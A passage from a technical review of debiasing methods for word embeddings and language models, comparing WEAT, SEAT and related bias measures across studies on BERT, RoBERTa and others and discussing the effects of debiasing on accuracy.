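McGovern tried the penalty on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia. The effect size for the association of gender with science and arts fell by 20 per cent, from 0.577 to 0.461. For the harmless association of instruments and weapons with pleasantness, it fell by 7 per cent, from 1.04 to 0.964. These figures are averages over ten runs, but McGovern does not report how much the runs differed.

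Accuracy on a test of word analogies stayed at about 35 per cent, which McGovern takes as a sign that the method changes only the offending vectors. The method is designed to do this, and the gender test has 32 words while the vocabulary has 44,806, so an analogy test would be unlikely to detect the change. Because only the vectors of listed words change, other words keep their existing associations, and the procedure has to be repeated for every new WEAT test.

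### The gender that debiasing leaves behind

All these methods were judged mostly by the scores they were designed to lower, or by similar ones. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) instead asked whether a word's gender lean could still be recovered from debiased vectors. They examined two well-known sets of vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues had produced the first by removing the gender direction from every word2vec word that is not gendered by definition. Zhao and colleagues had trained the second, GN-GloVe, with a modified loss that pushes gender information into the last number of each vector, which users can then drop, and pushes neutral words towards a right angle with the gender direction. GN-GloVe is therefore the more similar of the two to an association penalty.

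Gonen and Goldberg suspected that bias would survive because removing one direction barely changes the similarity between two words. For vectors of length 1, the cosine splits into two parts:

cos(w, v) = (w · g)(v · g) + (everything else)

Suppose the unit vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have a cosine of 0.60, and each has a component of 0.2 towards the female side of the gender direction g. Gender then contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the cosine. Removing that component from both vectors leaves 0.56, or 0.58 after rescaling them to length 1. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is almost as close to "receptionist" as before.

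They tested this in several ways, always using a word's lean in the original vectors as its gender label:

- **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had an algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two groups, without telling it anything about gender. They then checked how well the groups matched the labels.
- **Neighbours.** For each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this share with the word's own original lean. They repeated the test for a list of professions.
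- **Classification.** They trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others from their vectors.

| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
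| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in the clustering and classification tests. Debiasing changed every figure somewhat, but gender remained easy to recover.

Gonen and Goldberg also ran three WEAT tests, using people's names to represent the genders. The association of names with careers and families had a p-value of 0 in the debiased word2vec vectors and 0.00008 in GN-GloVe. For maths and arts, the p-values were 0.00016 and 0.00031, and for science and arts they were 0.047 and 0.0064. All six are below 0.05, although both methods had been presented as removing gender bias. However, the p-values don't show how much the associations shrank.

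The tests may detect topics as well as gender. Their strongly male words include "rookie", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and their strongly female ones include "bra", "diets" and "watercolors". An algorithm could separate many of these by distinguishing sport from clothes and hobbies, and a useful table of vectors has to keep those topics apart. A perfect score of 50 per cent may therefore be neither achievable nor desirable. The tests also use the most strongly gendered words, whose gender is easiest to recover.

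The objection doesn't remove the practical problem, though. Gonen and Goldberg describe a system that learns from past hiring decisions to rank résumés. Even without the words "he" or "she" in its input, it can learn to give higher scores to words that men's résumés tend to contain, and to similar words. This can happen whether the vectors encode gender or a set of topics that go with it. They conclude that a gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

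### Attempts to go further

Gonen and Goldberg expected similar results for adversarial debiasing, in which a second network tries to predict a word's gender lean from its vector and the main training works against it, but they did not test this. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* and found a clear difference. Clustering accuracy was 99.4 per cent in the original vectors, 88.9 per cent after removing the gender direction and 66 per cent after adversarial training. The neighbour correlation fell from 0.88 in the original vectors to 0.69 and 0.43 respectively.

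The evidence is thin because the vectors came from one short book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, with a vocabulary of 1,312 words. Kenna also reports no test of whether the vectors were still useful for other tasks, which matters because training that scrambled them would lower the same two figures.

Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020), in *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, targeted the neighbours directly. Their method, RAN-Debias, adjusts each word's vector to move it away from neighbours whose similarity depends on gender, keep it close to its original position, and make it perpendicular to the gender direction. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how much gender shapes the neighbourhoods in a set of word vectors. At their strictest threshold, untreated GloVe scored 0.115, GloVe without its gender direction 0.069, and RAN-Debias 0.040. GN-GloVe scored 0.142, higher than untreated GloVe.

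RAN-Debias was bound to do well on this score, since both use the same calculation of how much of a similarity is due to gender. But its vectors also kept their quality, with a correlation of 76.2 on the RG65 list against 75.3 for plain GloVe. The result for GN-GloVe is more informative, because the score was not designed alongside that method. It conflicts with the small improvement that Gonen and Goldberg measured, so even two measures of bias among neighbours can differ on whether a method helped.

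A third option is to remove more than one direction. *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projects all vectors onto the space perpendicular to the direction the classifier used, and repeats. One round is usually not enough because a new classifier can still predict gender from other directions. After enough rounds, no linear classifier does better than chance at predicting gender.

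More rounds also lower WEAT scores, but that may be a poor reason to run them, since scores can improve simply because a method changes the embedding table more. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single, better-aimed projection. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. The 35 rounds gave better WEAT scores, but most of their effects came after linear classifiers had stopped working. The paper therefore argues that the extra rounds are unlikely to remove subtler bias.

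### Does changing the table change the model?

All the evidence since the LSTM experiment concerns tables of vectors on their own. In a language model, it also matters whether the layers rely on the gender information in the table. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) followed how this information developed in an LSTM trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. After about four passes through the text, a single number in each vector was enough to tell words such as "son" and "daughter" apart with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 93 per cent for the whole vector. That number mainly marked female words, while information about male words was spread over the rest of the vector.

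The paper measures bias in sentences with 276 templates. One template produces "A janitor is playing the guitar", "A man is playing the guitar" and "A woman is playing the guitar". The score for "janitor" is the cosine between the model's vectors for the "janitor" and "man" sentences, minus the cosine for the "janitor" and "woman" sentences, averaged over all templates. The paper calls this a downstream task, but it is a contextual intrinsic measure.

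Across 54 occupations, a word's bias in the input embeddings partly predicted its bias in sentences. The 2022 study reports a correlation of 0.60 at the end of training. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026), a doctoral thesis that reworks the study, reports a rank correlation of 0.48.

They then applied the repeated projections from *Null It Out* to the trained model's input embeddings and left the other weights unchanged. Bias in sentences fell strongly. Perplexity hardly changed over the first three rounds but rose from the fourth onwards, so they regard three as the best compromise. The same edit worked much less well on a model trained on only one pass through the text, in which gender information was still spread more widely through each vector.

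A single round greatly reduced the lean of typically female occupations in the embeddings but increased the average lean of typically male ones. This fits the finding that one number mostly marks female words. In sentences, however, the first round mainly reduced male bias, and van der Wal and colleagues have no explanation for this. A developer who checked only the overall average would miss that one group's stereotype had become stronger.

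The experiment is good evidence that a model can depend on gender information in its embedding table. Its evidence about bias is more limited, partly because the projections changed every word, including "man" and "woman". If the model now distinguishes those two words less well, the difference between the two cosines in the score shrinks, even if "janitor" keeps its male association. The small change in perplexity suggests that the model had not lost the distinction altogether, but a test that leaves "man" and "woman" unedited would show how much of the fall in the score came from the occupation words.

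Second, the edit came after training, so the layers could not restore the association, as they can when a model is trained with a penalty. This may be why Bordia and Bowman's results were much less regular, though they also used a different measure.

van der Wal repeated parts of the study on two transformers, BERT and the 70-million-weight version of Pythia, a family of models that generate text from left to right. Gender was less concentrated than in the LSTM. A classifier needed up to 10 per cent of the numbers in each vector to reach high accuracy, and no single number beat all the others combined. Editing the input embeddings again changed bias in sentences, but the effect was weaker. The link between the two kinds of bias also developed differently. Over training, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.57 in Pythia but fell from 0.55 to 0.34 in BERT.

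The comparison is loose, since the three models differ in size, training text and how they split words. But the weaker effect makes sense in a network whose layers can use the whole sentence. Van der Wal also points out that the embedding table makes up a smaller share of the weights as models grow, so a study of bias must also examine the other layers.

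## Bias in sentences after debiasing a contextual model

Few researchers have trained a transformer with a WEAT or SEAT score in its loss and then measured its bias in sentences. The main direct evidence is Silva and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment. Others have penalised something related, such as a word's similarity to gendered words or a gap between predicted probabilities, so their results are indirect evidence about association penalties. SEAT scores usually fell in these studies, but it is less clear whether bias did, because SEAT scores also change a lot without any attempt to debias the model.

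### A WEAT penalty on RoBERTa

Silva and colleagues trained the base version of RoBERTa on SWAG, a dataset in which the model has to pick the right ending for an everyday situation from four options. They trained one version with only the loss for this task and another with the penalty described earlier, the sum of four WEAT scores, added to that loss. They do not report the value of λ they used. The penalised model picked the right ending in 82.2 per cent of cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for the best ordinary model.

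Positive scores in the table indicate bias towards men or European Americans, and an asterisk marks a result that is significant after correction for the number of tests. The sentence scores are t-statistics.

| Measure | Gender, task only | Gender, with penalty | Race, task only | Race, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT, careers | 0.91 | −0.006 | – | – |
| WEAT, maths | 0.63 | 0.003 | – | – |
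| WEAT, science | 0.70 | 0.0002 | – | – |
| WEAT, race | – | – | 0.21 | −0.002 |
| Sequence likelihood, anger | 14.4* | −7.7* | −13.5* | −8.6* |
| Sequence likelihood, fear | 14.2* | −10.0* | −15.0* | −9.9* |
| Sequence likelihood, sadness | 14.8* | −10.9* | −14.6* | −9.0* |
| Sequence likelihood, joy | 16.5* | −11.4* | −13.3* | −8.0* |
| Pronoun ranking, anger | 10.6* | 37.3* | −0.03 | −2.6 |
| Pronoun ranking, fear | 8.0* | 36.8* | 2.7 | −5.9* |
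| Pronoun ranking, sadness | 10.2* | 37.9* | 1.3 | −7.0* |
| Pronoun ranking, joy | 0.1 | 37.8* | −3.9* | −10.6* |

All eight sequence tests were significant both with and without the penalty. On pronoun ranking, the number of significant results rose from four out of eight without the penalty to seven with it, even though the WEAT scores were near zero.

Silva and colleagues also conclude that the penalty exaggerated gender bias on the pronoun test, but the evidence for this is weaker. A t-statistic divides the average difference between groups by its standard error, so it can rise because the difference grew or because it became more consistent from sentence to sentence. The raw probabilities would show which happened, but the paper does not give them.

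With the penalty, the pronoun scores for gender were also oddly similar across emotions. All four lay between 36.8 and 37.9, whereas without it they ranged from 0.1 for joy to 10.6 for anger. A stereotype about emotions should make some emotions lean more male than others, so this looks more like a general shift towards male words. Weight tying could be the cause, since moving the rows for gendered words also changes how likely RoBERTa is to predict them. Training on SWAG would not correct the change, since its loss depends only on the choice of an ending. But pronoun ranking is supposed to cancel general preferences, so this explanation is a guess.

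The direction of the unpenalised model's bias is uncertain, because its pronoun scores lean towards men in the paper's table but the text describes them as leaning towards women. If the text is right, the penalty reversed the lean as well as strengthening it. Ordinary training on SWAG by itself raised the sequence scores for gender from between 4.2 and 4.6 to at least 14.2. Silva and colleagues report one run per setting, so it is unclear how much a second run would differ.

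### Penalising gender in the hidden layers

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, applied a penalty to the vectors inside the model. They built it in four steps:

1. From a collection of news commentary, take sentences that contain a single gendered word, such as "she", or a single stereotyped word, such as "nurse". This gave about 11,000 sentences with feminine words, 42,000 with masculine words and 34,000 with stereotyped words.
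2. For each gendered word a, average its contextual vectors over all its sentences to get v(a). Do this separately in every layer.
3. For each stereotyped word t in each sentence x, penalise the squared product of its vector h(t, x) with every v(a).
4. Add a second term that keeps the vectors in the sentences with gendered words close to their original values.

total loss = 0.2 × sum of (v(a) · h(t, x))² + 0.8 × squared change in the vectors

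The penalty is stricter than WEAT or SEAT because it pushes a word away from both "he" and "she" even when the word is equally close to them and so leans toward neither. Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights using development data from the SEAT test of names, careers and families, so their results on that test are less independent than their results on the maths and science tests.

They tried the method on five models, including ELECTRA, a BERT-type model trained to spot replaced words. As a control, they repeated the procedure with words drawn at random from the two lists. The table shows SEAT scores for careers, maths and science, in that order, and an asterisk marks p below 0.01. The last column gives the average score on five language tasks for the original, penalised and control models.

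| Model | Original | Penalised | Random words | Average task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04*, 0.18, 0.81* | 0.68*, −0.09, 0.60* | 1.16*, −0.08, −0.29 | 75.8, 74.9, 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21*, 1.34*, 1.01* | 0.51*, 0.15, 0.02 | 1.39*, 0.40*, 0.39* | 80.6, 68.7, 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 0.30, 0.48*, 1.12* | 0.16, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.41*, 0.34, 1.08* | 79.2, 67.5, 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26*, 0.31, 0.74* | 0.70*, −0.83, −0.66 | 1.35*, 0.66*, −0.25 | 70.9, 71.5, 71.6 |
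| ELECTRA | 0.16, 0.46*, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.43*, 0.49*, −0.22 | 72.0, 73.6, 72.6 |

In BERT, the average size of the three scores fell by about a third, but the two significant associations remained significant. In ELECTRA, two scores rose and one fell.

Counting significant results can mislead. DistilBERT's count fell from two to one after debiasing, but the average size of its three scores barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.73, because the maths and science scores had become −0.83 and −0.66. SEAT's permutation test detects only associations in the stereotyped direction, not reversed ones, so in another version of BERT in the same study, a score of 0.47 is significant but one of −1.18 is not.

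RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the largest reductions, but they also lost about 12 points on the language tasks. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these models are more sensitive to fine-tuning and lost some of what they had learned. The control lowered both models' task scores by as much. In RoBERTa, it also lowered the average size of the SEAT scores from 1.19 to 0.73, while the real penalty lowered it to 0.23. About half of RoBERTa's improvement may therefore not depend on the choice of words. However, the control used words from the same lists, so it may have weakened some gender associations too. In ALBERT, the control left the average almost unchanged, which is better evidence that the penalty itself reduced the scores.

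RoBERTa also retains much gender information despite its low scores for maths and science. Kaneko and Bollegala plotted how similar each stereotyped word was to the feminine and masculine vectors, on a scale where 1 means as similar as a gendered word. After debiasing, RoBERTa's stereotyped words were still spread between about 0 and 1, and Kaneko and Bollegala describe the model as under-debiased. The plot and the SEAT scores may differ because the plot averages over all layers, while the scores come from the final one. But SEAT, like WEAT, can also miss the gender associations of individual words.

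The choice of layers also mattered. When the penalty covered every token in a sentence but only the last layer, BERT's score rose from 1.04 to 1.51 for careers and from 0.81 to 1.52 for science. Penalising only the stereotyped word, in all layers, worked best overall. ALBERT's careers score, averaged over its layers, was then 0.46, compared with 1.15 when the penalty covered only the last layer. The advantage was smaller in BERT, where the scores were 0.44 and 0.56, and for maths the last-layer version had the lower score.

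Kaneko and Bollegala also tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in an occupation and a gendered word. Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so the right answer is "neutral". The average probability of this answer rose from 82.3 to 87.8 per cent with the penalty and to 85.8 per cent with the random words. The control with random words therefore produced nearly two thirds of the penalty's gain.

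### Finding the attention heads behind a SEAT score

The attention step in each of BERT's 12 layers has 12 parallel parts called heads. Yang and colleagues used the absolute SEAT score to find the heads that contribute most to gender bias, without retraining the model. They multiplied each head's output by a number m, set to 1, and calculated the derivative of |SEAT| with respect to m. A positive derivative means that reducing m slightly would lower the score. The derivative was near zero for most of the 144 heads and much higher for a few. These biased heads appeared in all layers, which fits Kaneko and Bollegala's finding that penalising a single layer is not enough.

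A high derivative shows only that a head affects SEAT, so Yang and colleagues checked the heads on other text. They took sentences with gender stereotypes from a Reddit forum, such as one calling women emotional, and replaced "women" with "men". In one biased head, attention from "emotional" to the gendered word fell from 0.0167 to 0.0073. Over 500 sentences, attention in the biased heads was significantly higher for the stereotyped version in both BERT (t = 3.18) and GPT-2 (t = 2.90). The other heads showed no significant difference. Biased heads for race in BERT showed a similar but weaker result (t = 2.32).

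This is some evidence that SEAT detects something real inside the model. But a difference in one attention head may not affect the output, because later layers can cancel it. Yang and colleagues report that switching off a few of the most biased heads reduced bias with little harm to language modelling. They also examined models debiased by four earlier methods, including Kaneko and Bollegala's, and suggest that such methods may hide stereotypes instead of removing them.

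The same analysis gave a bias score of 0.27 for LLaMA-2 with 7 billion weights and 0.18 for its chat version. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the difference. But the difference is small, and ordinary fine-tuning can change a SEAT score by more than that.

### Penalising predictions and checking SEAT

Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021), in *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, penalised BERT's word probabilities and then measured bias with SEAT. They trained the model further in two stages and called the result DebiasBERT. The equalising stage adds this term to the word-prediction loss:

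λ × average of |ln( P(group A word) / P(group B word) )|

The average covers 65 word pairs for gender, such as "she" and "he", and six pairs for race. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.1 and "he" 0.4, that pair contributes ln 4, or 1.39. The declustering stage adds a similar term for the total probabilities of two groups of words that are neutral in meaning but stereotyped, such as "delicate" and "receptionist" against "arrogant" and "bodyguard". This stage is meant to break up the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found in debiased static vectors.

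The table gives the average SEAT score over six tests. Unmodified BERT scored 0.355 for gender and 0.236 for race.

| Further training text | Gender: no penalty | Gender: equalising | Gender: both stages | Race: no penalty | Race: equalising | Race: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.352 | 0.135 | 0.100 | 0.490 | 0.368 | 0.314 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.473 | 0.173 | 0.422 | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.284 |
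| Brown corpus | 0.373 | 0.255 | 0.172 | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.274 |

After both stages, the race score was higher than that of unmodified BERT on all three texts. Further training without a penalty also raised the score, to 0.490 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.396 on the Brown corpus. Compared with a model trained on the same text without the penalty, the full method lowered the race score on these two and raised it only on WikiText-103.

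Equalising lowered every score in the table. Declustering then lowered three scores and raised three. The largest increase was for gender on WikiText-103, where declustering undid most of the improvement from equalising. These figures also somewhat favour the method, because Garimella and colleagues chose λ by its effect on a separate set of SEAT templates.

They offer two reasons for the poor results on race. SEAT represents racial groups by first names, while the penalty uses terms for the groups themselves. The six pairs also describe race crudely, since they include "slave" and "manager" as well as "homeless" and "leader".

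Human judgements of the model's predictions were more encouraging. Garimella and colleagues collected BERT's ten most likely completions for 50 templates on gender and 50 on race. American crowdworkers marked 28 per cent of the gender completions as biased against women, 2 per cent as biased against men and 8 per cent as biased against both. They marked 4 per cent of DebiasBERT's gender completions as more biased than BERT's. For race, they marked 26 per cent of BERT's completions as more biased against African Americans, and 6 per cent of DebiasBERT's as more biased than BERT's. Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.28 for gender and 0.36 for race on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

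Before debiasing, BERT's top completions for a Black doctor included "evil" and "dangerous", while those for a Caucasian doctor included "patient" and "helpful". After debiasing, the two lists were nearly identical, with "nervous", "happy" and "powerful" in both, though the model had not become more accurate about doctors.

This improvement did not carry over well to longer text. Garimella and colleagues used DebiasBERT to read news articles and a second network, trained from scratch, to write summaries. They measured how unevenly adjectives and adverbs occur near male and female words. On CNN/Daily Mail, this measure fell only from 1.90 to 1.83, although SEAT had fallen from 0.355 to 0.100. Adding a penalty to the summary-writing network brought the measure down to 0.99, but a large fall was to be expected because the penalty uses almost the same co-occurrence counts as the measure.

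### The study that found SEAT erratic

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* also changed how BERT learns to predict words. During further training on books, the model had to predict nouns without seeing the gendered words in the sentence, and gendered words without seeing the nouns. One version added a penalty on the gap between the scores for paired words such as "he" and "she".

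The study applied the CrowS-Pairs scoring method to WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations and pronouns. In two of its four parts, unmodified BERT preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 60 per cent of cases. On the test part of this pair, the figure fell to 52.3 per cent with the changed predictions alone and 54.0 per cent with the added penalty. The version without the penalty was closer to 50 per cent in three of the four parts, so most of the benefit seems to come from hiding the words.

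On SEAT, however, the average size of the six gender scores rose slightly, from 0.35 to 0.38. One of the maths scores went from 0.25 to −0.68, with a p-value of 0.99. Nearly every random division of the words had a higher score than the observed one, so the reversed association was itself unusual. The study counts it among the results with no significant bias.

The study concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT, but some of its figures look like mistakes. After debiasing, a science score of 0.72 has a p-value of 0.63, and a maths score of −0.02 has a p-value of 0.04. A permutation test in the stereotyped direction should give a low p-value for the science score and a high one for the maths score. In unmodified BERT, a lower score of 0.64 on the same science test was significant. These apparent errors weaken the argument from p-values, but they do not explain why the stereotyped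 preferences on WinoBias shrank while the SEAT scores, on average, did not.

A third version of the model learned to predict the gender of words from examples with swapped labels. It gave "he" and "she" about equal probabilities, but in a sentence about a doctor both were very low. The ratio of the two probabilities would make the debiasing look successful because it doesn't reflect how low they are. According to the study, the training may have removed the information needed to predict any gendered pronoun.

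### How much SEAT moves without debiasing

The clearest evidence of noise comes from *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which debiased models while fine-tuning them on a task. The method hides the gendered words in each training example, has the model fill the gaps, and then trains it to give the altered example the original label. In a sample of 300 examples, the model filled in a neutral word in 46 per cent of cases, the original word in 29 per cent and a word of the opposite gender in 17 per cent. As a control, a random variant replaced 5 per cent of all tokens, gendered or not.

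The table shows the average size of six SEAT scores after fine-tuning on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random variant | Gender-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.176 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.181 | 0.343 | 0.096 |
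| BERT, QNLI | 0.365 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.210 | 0.201 | 0.166 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.230 |

Gender-tuning had the lowest average in every row, and that consistency counts in its favour. But the random variant, which does nothing specific to gender, nearly doubled BERT's score on CoLA and halved it on QNLI. A method could therefore produce changes of this size without making a model more or less biased.

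The individual tests are even less stable. After ordinary fine-tuning, one of BERT's maths scores was 1.15 on SST-2, 0.15 on CoLA and 0.58 on QNLI. Gender-tuning lowered the SST-2 score to 0.31. This drop accounts for the whole improvement in that row, since the average of the other five scores rose from 0.11 to 0.15. Across both models and all three tasks, 14 of the 36 individual scores were higher with gender-tuning than without it.

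Fine-tuning can also change the score of a debiased model. *What Changed?* (2022), a study of several debiasing methods, reports that all of them lowered BERT's score on the test of names, careers and families. Fine-tuning on the Jigsaw dataset then lowered the score further, while fine-tuning on the RtGender dataset raised it. CrowS-Pairs scores changed less after fine-tuning.

Unmodified BERT's SEAT score varies between studies. On the test of names, careers and families, it scored 0.48 in the 2024 study that described SEAT as erratic, 0.93 in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023), 1.04 in Kaneko and Bollegala's experiment and 1.05 in Husse and Spitz's rerun. Kaneko and Bollegala's debiased BERT scored 0.68, so it would look more biased than the unmodified model in the 2024 study. SEAT scores are comparable only if they come from the same code, templates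 and model version.

An estimate of uncertainty would help readers judge such differences. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) used bootstrapping, which recalculates a score many times on randomly redrawn test items. BERT's average SEAT score was 0.61 ± 0.29. It was 0.40 ± 0.20 with counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped, and 0.37 ± 0.19 with the repeated projections from *Null It Out*. The three ranges overlap considerably.

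Overlapping ranges do not prove that the methods had no effect, because all the models were tested on the same items. If some items score high in every model, they widen every range without affecting the differences between models. A more informative analysis would redraw the items repeatedly, calculate the change from the original model each time, and report the range of that change.

### When measures disagree consistently

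Some measures of bias may disagree because they measure different things. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* includes results for Auto-Debias, a method that searches for prompts on which a model's predictions differ most between groups, then trains the model to reduce those differences. BERT's average SEAT score rose from 0.621 to 0.671, while its StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores moved closer to the ideal of 50. Auto-Debias acts on predictions, which StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also use, so it may have changed the model's word predictions without changing the angles between its sentence vectors. The rise in SEAT is also small enough that it could be noise.

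The contrast is larger in *FineDeb* (2023), which compared the FineDeb debiasing method with five earlier ones. FineDeb had nearly perfect StereoSet scores for race and religion, but on SEAT it beat only one other method for race and none for religion. The paper points to the same difference between embeddings and predictions.

The ranking of methods depends on the measure. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) used SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The repeated projections from *Null It Out* did best on SEAT, but they edit the vectors from which SEAT is calculated, so a good SEAT score is weaker evidence for this method than for one that acts on predictions.

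Researchers noticed such problems early. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) found that BERT's WEAT scores varied widely between layers and that debiasing sometimes reversed an association. It suggested that the word lists might not capture gender and race properly in BERT. The same measures are still in use. *RobustDebias* (2026) evaluates a new method with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and includes CrowS-Pairs despite its known faults because many other studies use it.

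### Unchanged bias, increased bias and noise

When a static bias score falls but a contextual one stays stable or rises, the bias may be unchanged, it may have actually increased, or the contextual score may be too noisy to tell, and each explanation requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The bias is unchanged | Sentence tests of the same stereotype as the penalty, with new words, and a range for the change that is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful fall |
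| The bias has increased | A larger gap in raw probabilities, in several training runs, compared with models trained on the same text without the penalty |
| The difference is noise | Repeated runs without any debiasing whose scores vary about as much as the reported change |
| The measures detect different things | The same disagreement in several runs, for example lower stereotyped preferences but unchanged vectors each time |

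A non-significant change is not enough to support the first claim. If a SEAT score falls by 0.05 and the range for that change is from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.25, the bias may have halved, stayed the same or grown. Silva and colleagues' experiment cannot support the claim for the career stereotype because its sentences were about emotions.

The control matters as much as the measure when claiming that bias has increased. Garimella and colleagues included a control model trained on the same text without a penalty, and this comparison changed the interpretation of their race results. Silva and colleagues also had a suitable control, but they had only one run of each model and no raw probabilities. Their pronoun scores are therefore a reason to suspect that a static penalty can increase bias, and the experiment is worth repeating.

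The simplest way to detect noise is to train each model several times. Suppose five ordinary runs give average SEAT scores of 0.18, 0.25, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.37, and five runs with a penalty give 0.12, 0.20, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.34. The means are 0.28 and 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.05, so these runs don't establish that the penalty reduced bias. Someone who had trained each model only once could have reported that the penalty removed two thirds of the bias (0.37 to 0.12) or that it nearly doubled it (0.18 to 0.34).

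## Effects on accuracy and language ability

A debiasing penalty can lower a model's bias score but also raise its perplexity, reduce its average accuracy on benchmarks, or reduce its accuracy on text about the groups the penalty concerns. These effects need separate measurements, because average accuracy can stay level while accuracy on text about women, for example, falls.

### Why a penalty can hurt, do nothing or help

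A debiasing penalty reduces accuracy when it removes information that a task needs. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted a transformer to write equally positive text about different occupations, such as baker and accountant, so they penalised the distance between its internal vectors for prompts that differ only in the occupation. If this penalty is too strong, the model learns to ignore the occupation, and its text about a baker may have nothing to do with baking. They therefore also tried a version that compares the vectors only after a sentiment classifier has processed them, so the model can keep differences unrelated to sentiment.

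A training step that weakens the link between "nurse" and "she" may also disturb the processing of other sentences, because the model uses the same weights for all of them.

The damage from debiasing can disappear if developers later fine-tune the model on a task, because the model relearns what the task requires from the labelled examples. A debiasing penalty sometimes even helps, as other regularisers do, by stopping the model from fitting chance patterns in its training text. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, a model with a projection penalty had a lower perplexity than the model without one, and Bordia and Bowman saw small falls in perplexity on CNN/Daily Mail.

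In general, though, they expected perplexity to rise, because an unbiased model gives male and female words equal probability even where the text does not. The rise should be very small. Suppose "the doctor said that" is followed by "he" 70 per cent of the time and "she" 30 per cent. A model that matches these figures has an average loss of 0.611 on the pronoun, and one that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. If one token in a hundred is such a pronoun, the overall loss rises by 0.0008 and perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent. A much larger rise suggests that the penalty has disturbed predictions unrelated to gender.

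### Damage that benchmark averages hide

Many debiasing studies check accuracy with GLUE, a set of nine tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. Debiasing often appears to do little harm on this test. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, for example, one method lowered BERT's GLUE average from 77.74 to 77.52. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, examined how many GLUE items could reveal damage from gender debiasing.

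They searched the development data for items containing female words, male words or occupations. Depending on the task, 17 to 41 per cent of items contained a female word, 8 to 34 per cent an occupation and 69 to 100 per cent a male word. The figures for male words look too high. For example, 79 per cent of sentences from film reviews supposedly contained a word such as "he" or "man". The search may have counted the "he" in "the", in which case the male items are close to a random sample of each task.

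Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on every task with three debiasing methods. The first added copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped, the second used stronger dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and the third applied Kaneko and Bollegala's penalty on the hidden layers. The table shows the average change in score from ordinary BERT across the nine tasks.

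| Method | All items | Female words | Male words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped text | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Stronger dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Hidden-layer penalty | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

With the hidden-layer penalty, scores fell twice as much on items with female words as on all items. On three tasks, the overall score rose while the score on items with female words fell. In the largest task, where the model judges whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, the overall score changed by +0.14 and the score on items with female words by −0.12.

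Many of these differences are tiny. On film reviews with female words, the penalty's loss of 0.15 points is less than a third of one item out of 187. It is presumably an average over several runs, but the table does not show how much the runs varied. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers swapped the gendered pronouns in a growing share of sentences, from none to all, for the three largest tasks. The loss on the selected items grew with the share, whereas the loss over all items went up and down on two of the tasks. Some of this loss is specific to swapping, which also produces sentences such as "He gets pregnant".

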